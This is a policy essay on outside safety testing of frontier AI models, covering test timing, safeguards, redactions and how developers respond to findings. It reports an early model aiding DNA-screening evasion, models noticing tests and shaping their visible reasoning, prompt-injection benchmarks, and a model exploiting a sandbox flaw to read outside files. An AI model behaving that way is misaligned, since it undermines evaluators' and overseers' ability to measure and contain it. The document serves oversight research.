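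Testing the earlier versions was still useful. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help get around that screening. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused all of them with the filters off. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused every request with the filters off.

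An outside finding clearly changed this model before launch. The danger to the public was smaller than 2.1% suggests, because versions with the full safeguards refused the task throughout. But a user might get past the filters, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers, so the model's own refusals still matter. As with any retest, the perfect score is weaker evidence about requests the test doesn't contain.

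METR's conclusions about Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before release, and concern a version that METR's later assessment calls "Model 3 Early". Readers should give less weight to a result when the developer kept training the model afterwards.

Whether a test was run with safeguards on matters as much as its date. AISI switched off the hacking safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and set them to attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it. AISI states in its summary that the results do not reflect what the models do with safeguards on, which makes it harder to present the results as a test of the public product.

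METR describes having access to Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio to GPT-6.2 Astra, that resembles AL1, the most basic of the three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues. METR could read the model's written reasoning, which may show that a model has noticed the test or is holding back, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

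OpenAI saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests than it had with GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a guide to the system card (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a model behaves better in what looks like a test, even a fully independent team will get results that are too reassuring. Testers may therefore need more access now than they did two years ago.

### When testers run out of hard tasks

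METR published four summaries of tests on Anthropic's models between June and November 2026. The tester stayed the same, but its evidence changed.

In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Mythos 5. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. An upper bound on the model's ability requires tasks the model fails, and METR said it would have to develop more hard tasks before its tests alone could set one.

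By September, METR's tests played a smaller part. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

METR had therefore renewed its methods, which is a good answer to the last question on the checklist. But much of its evidence now came from the company under test. An interviewer can notice a vague or inconsistent reply, but will find it much harder to notice that the company ran a benchmark incorrectly. OpenAI, for example, corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly. It recorded the correction in a dated change log, a practice other developers should copy.

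Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 says that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own assessment of the risk from automated AI research. This agreement is some evidence for the assessment, because METR knows the subject and could have disagreed. It is weaker evidence than a separate measurement would be, because both conclusions rest partly on Anthropic's data. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR warned that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in the company's policies.

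Working with a well-known tester doesn't guarantee new attacks. OpenAI and Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated red-teaming tools, tested GPT-6 Astra against 1,810 selected attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the attacks came from contests held by April, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The test measured resistance to attacks people had already found, so it was closer to a benchmark than to a search for new weaknesses.

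### What the developer can remove

METR's recent work for Anthropic had three different publication arrangements. The second row below covers *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviews part of the August report.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
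| Test of Mythos 5.2 | The model, through its developer interface, and some information from the company | Review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| Review of part of the August risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes; Anthropic redacted nothing, and the conclusions stayed the same |
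| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Much more internal information | Redact anything that wasn't public | METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

The outside testers with the deepest access had their work redacted most heavily, as expected, because a reviewer who reads only a report sees little confidential information. Judging testers by how much they can publish would therefore favour those who saw least.

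The third arrangement still has the best rule for readers. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. With the Mythos 5.2 summary, readers know that Anthropic could edit the text, but they can't tell what it changed. METR solved that problem in its review of the February risk report by publishing both versions.

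The missing evidence in the third case is important. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At 1.9, a year's progress would take a little over six months, and at 3 it would take four. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Other experts might interpret it differently if they could see it.

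Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep the information from the public, but a second reviewer could still check the redacted text in confidence. Anthropic accepted this idea in a risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, where it said it would show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

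Reviewers aren't always asked to judge what a company withholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed whether Anthropic's February report gave enough information, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed with its claims, but not whether Anthropic was right to leave out some non-public evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Giving every reviewer both versions would let them judge what readers are missing.

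A company's right to veto an outside report is worse than a right to redact it, even if the company never uses the veto. Readers can see that something is missing from a redacted report, but they may never learn that a vetoed report existed. Developers could fix this by announcing each outside review when it starts, so that the public would notice if no report followed. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their terms before Anthropic announced its programme for embedded evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

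### Effects on users and society

Both companies now test for some of the harms that evaluations focused only on catastrophic risk miss. Anthropic's September card has sections on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, child safety, political bias and elections. OpenAI's covers emotional reliance, medical answers and how the model treats users under 18. But the companies ran these tests on users' well-being themselves, while the outside testing described above concentrated on AI research, biology, hacking and alignment.

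The way a company counts failures can make a large difference. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra talk at length with simulated users about mental health, and reported the share of the model's replies that were safe. Suppose that share were 99% and each conversation contained 50 replies. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer users would be affected, but each would receive several bad replies. For someone in distress, the share of conversations with any unsafe reply matters more than how safe the average reply is. An outside clinician could have asked for both figures before the test began.

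Tests with simulated users also leave some questions unanswered. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and measured effects on simulated people.

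Anthropic was right not to treat that score as proof that the model can manipulate real people. But the score isn't reassuring either, and Anthropic released the model without settling the question. An independent study with consenting human participants and harmless topics could reduce the uncertainty.

### How developers answer findings

OpenAI's change to GPT-6.2 Astra is the best example above of a company responding directly, because SecureBio could test the new version and publish the results.

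Anthropic's September card contains a less complete example. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic disclosed this and rated it "low severity". The disclosure is welcome, but the developer's rating would be more credible alongside one from the partner or another expert.

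Outside tests also contributed to Anthropic's decision to raise its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in hacking evaluations. It still went ahead with the release.

It is harder to tell what finding would have stopped Anthropic. Writing about the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card, Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asked what score would have. He disagreed with its decision on one of its autonomy thresholds, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. Anthropic may have had good grounds for that decision, but a response to a finding is strongest when the developer committed to it before knowing the result. Without a stated trigger, a company can acknowledge any finding,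 call it consistent with its expectations and carry on.

### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Developers can defend limits on outside testing by citing security, speed and a shortage of qualified testers. Each reason explains some limits better than others.

Security is a good reason not to publish a working attack or the details of a training method, but it is a weak reason to restrict tests of how a public chatbot treats a lonely teenager. Testers can run those tests in the public app without any secret information.

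Time is a real constraint, since a developer may finish the launch version only days before release. SecureBio's experience shows that four days of testing can produce an important finding, but not that four days are enough, because nobody knows what a longer test would have found. The argument that time is short is less convincing for Mythos 5.2, because nearly seven weeks passed between METR's observations and the release. Even if the final version was ready only at the end of that period, Anthropic could have reserved a few days for METR to repeat its most important tests.

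The shortage of testers is the most convincing reason in biology, hacking and AI research. AISI appears in both companies' latest system cards, and METR struggled to produce tasks hard enough for one new model before the next arrived. Hiring more people would not solve the shortage immediately, because good tests take time to build. Developers could pay for that work between launches without choosing the tasks or seeing them in advance.

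The shortage explains much less about testing for effects on society, because there are far more clinicians, teachers and election officials than people who can test whether a model might automate AI research. Many of these professionals would need training and help from a technical tester, but the non-profit that checked seven AI services before the November elections showed that outsiders can do useful work without special access.

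### Best practice and the widest gaps

A developer could improve quickly by combining what the best testers and companies already do. In its system card, it would name every outside team and begin each team's account with a note on payment and editing rights, as METR's summaries do. It would also give the dates and versions as precisely as SecureBio did. It would supply testers with models with and without safeguards, and let them say what it had redacted and how much the redactions mattered. It would fix problems and have the new version retested, as OpenAI did, and keep a public log of corrections. For later models, it could keep experienced testers as long as they brought new tasks and at least one new team joined them.

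Companies offer little good practice to copy on two questions. The first is who chooses the testers, because developers still control access to unreleased models. Even Anthropic's Trust can only approve or reject reviewers the company proposes.

Independent tests of AI's effects on society have found serious problems with companion apps and with chatbots' answers about elections, but mostly in products already on sale. The companies' own tests cover some of the same subjects before release, and outside teams could start from their methods. A developer could begin with one subject, such as self-harm, and let an independent pool choose the clinicians, design the test and publish the results before the next model goes on sale.
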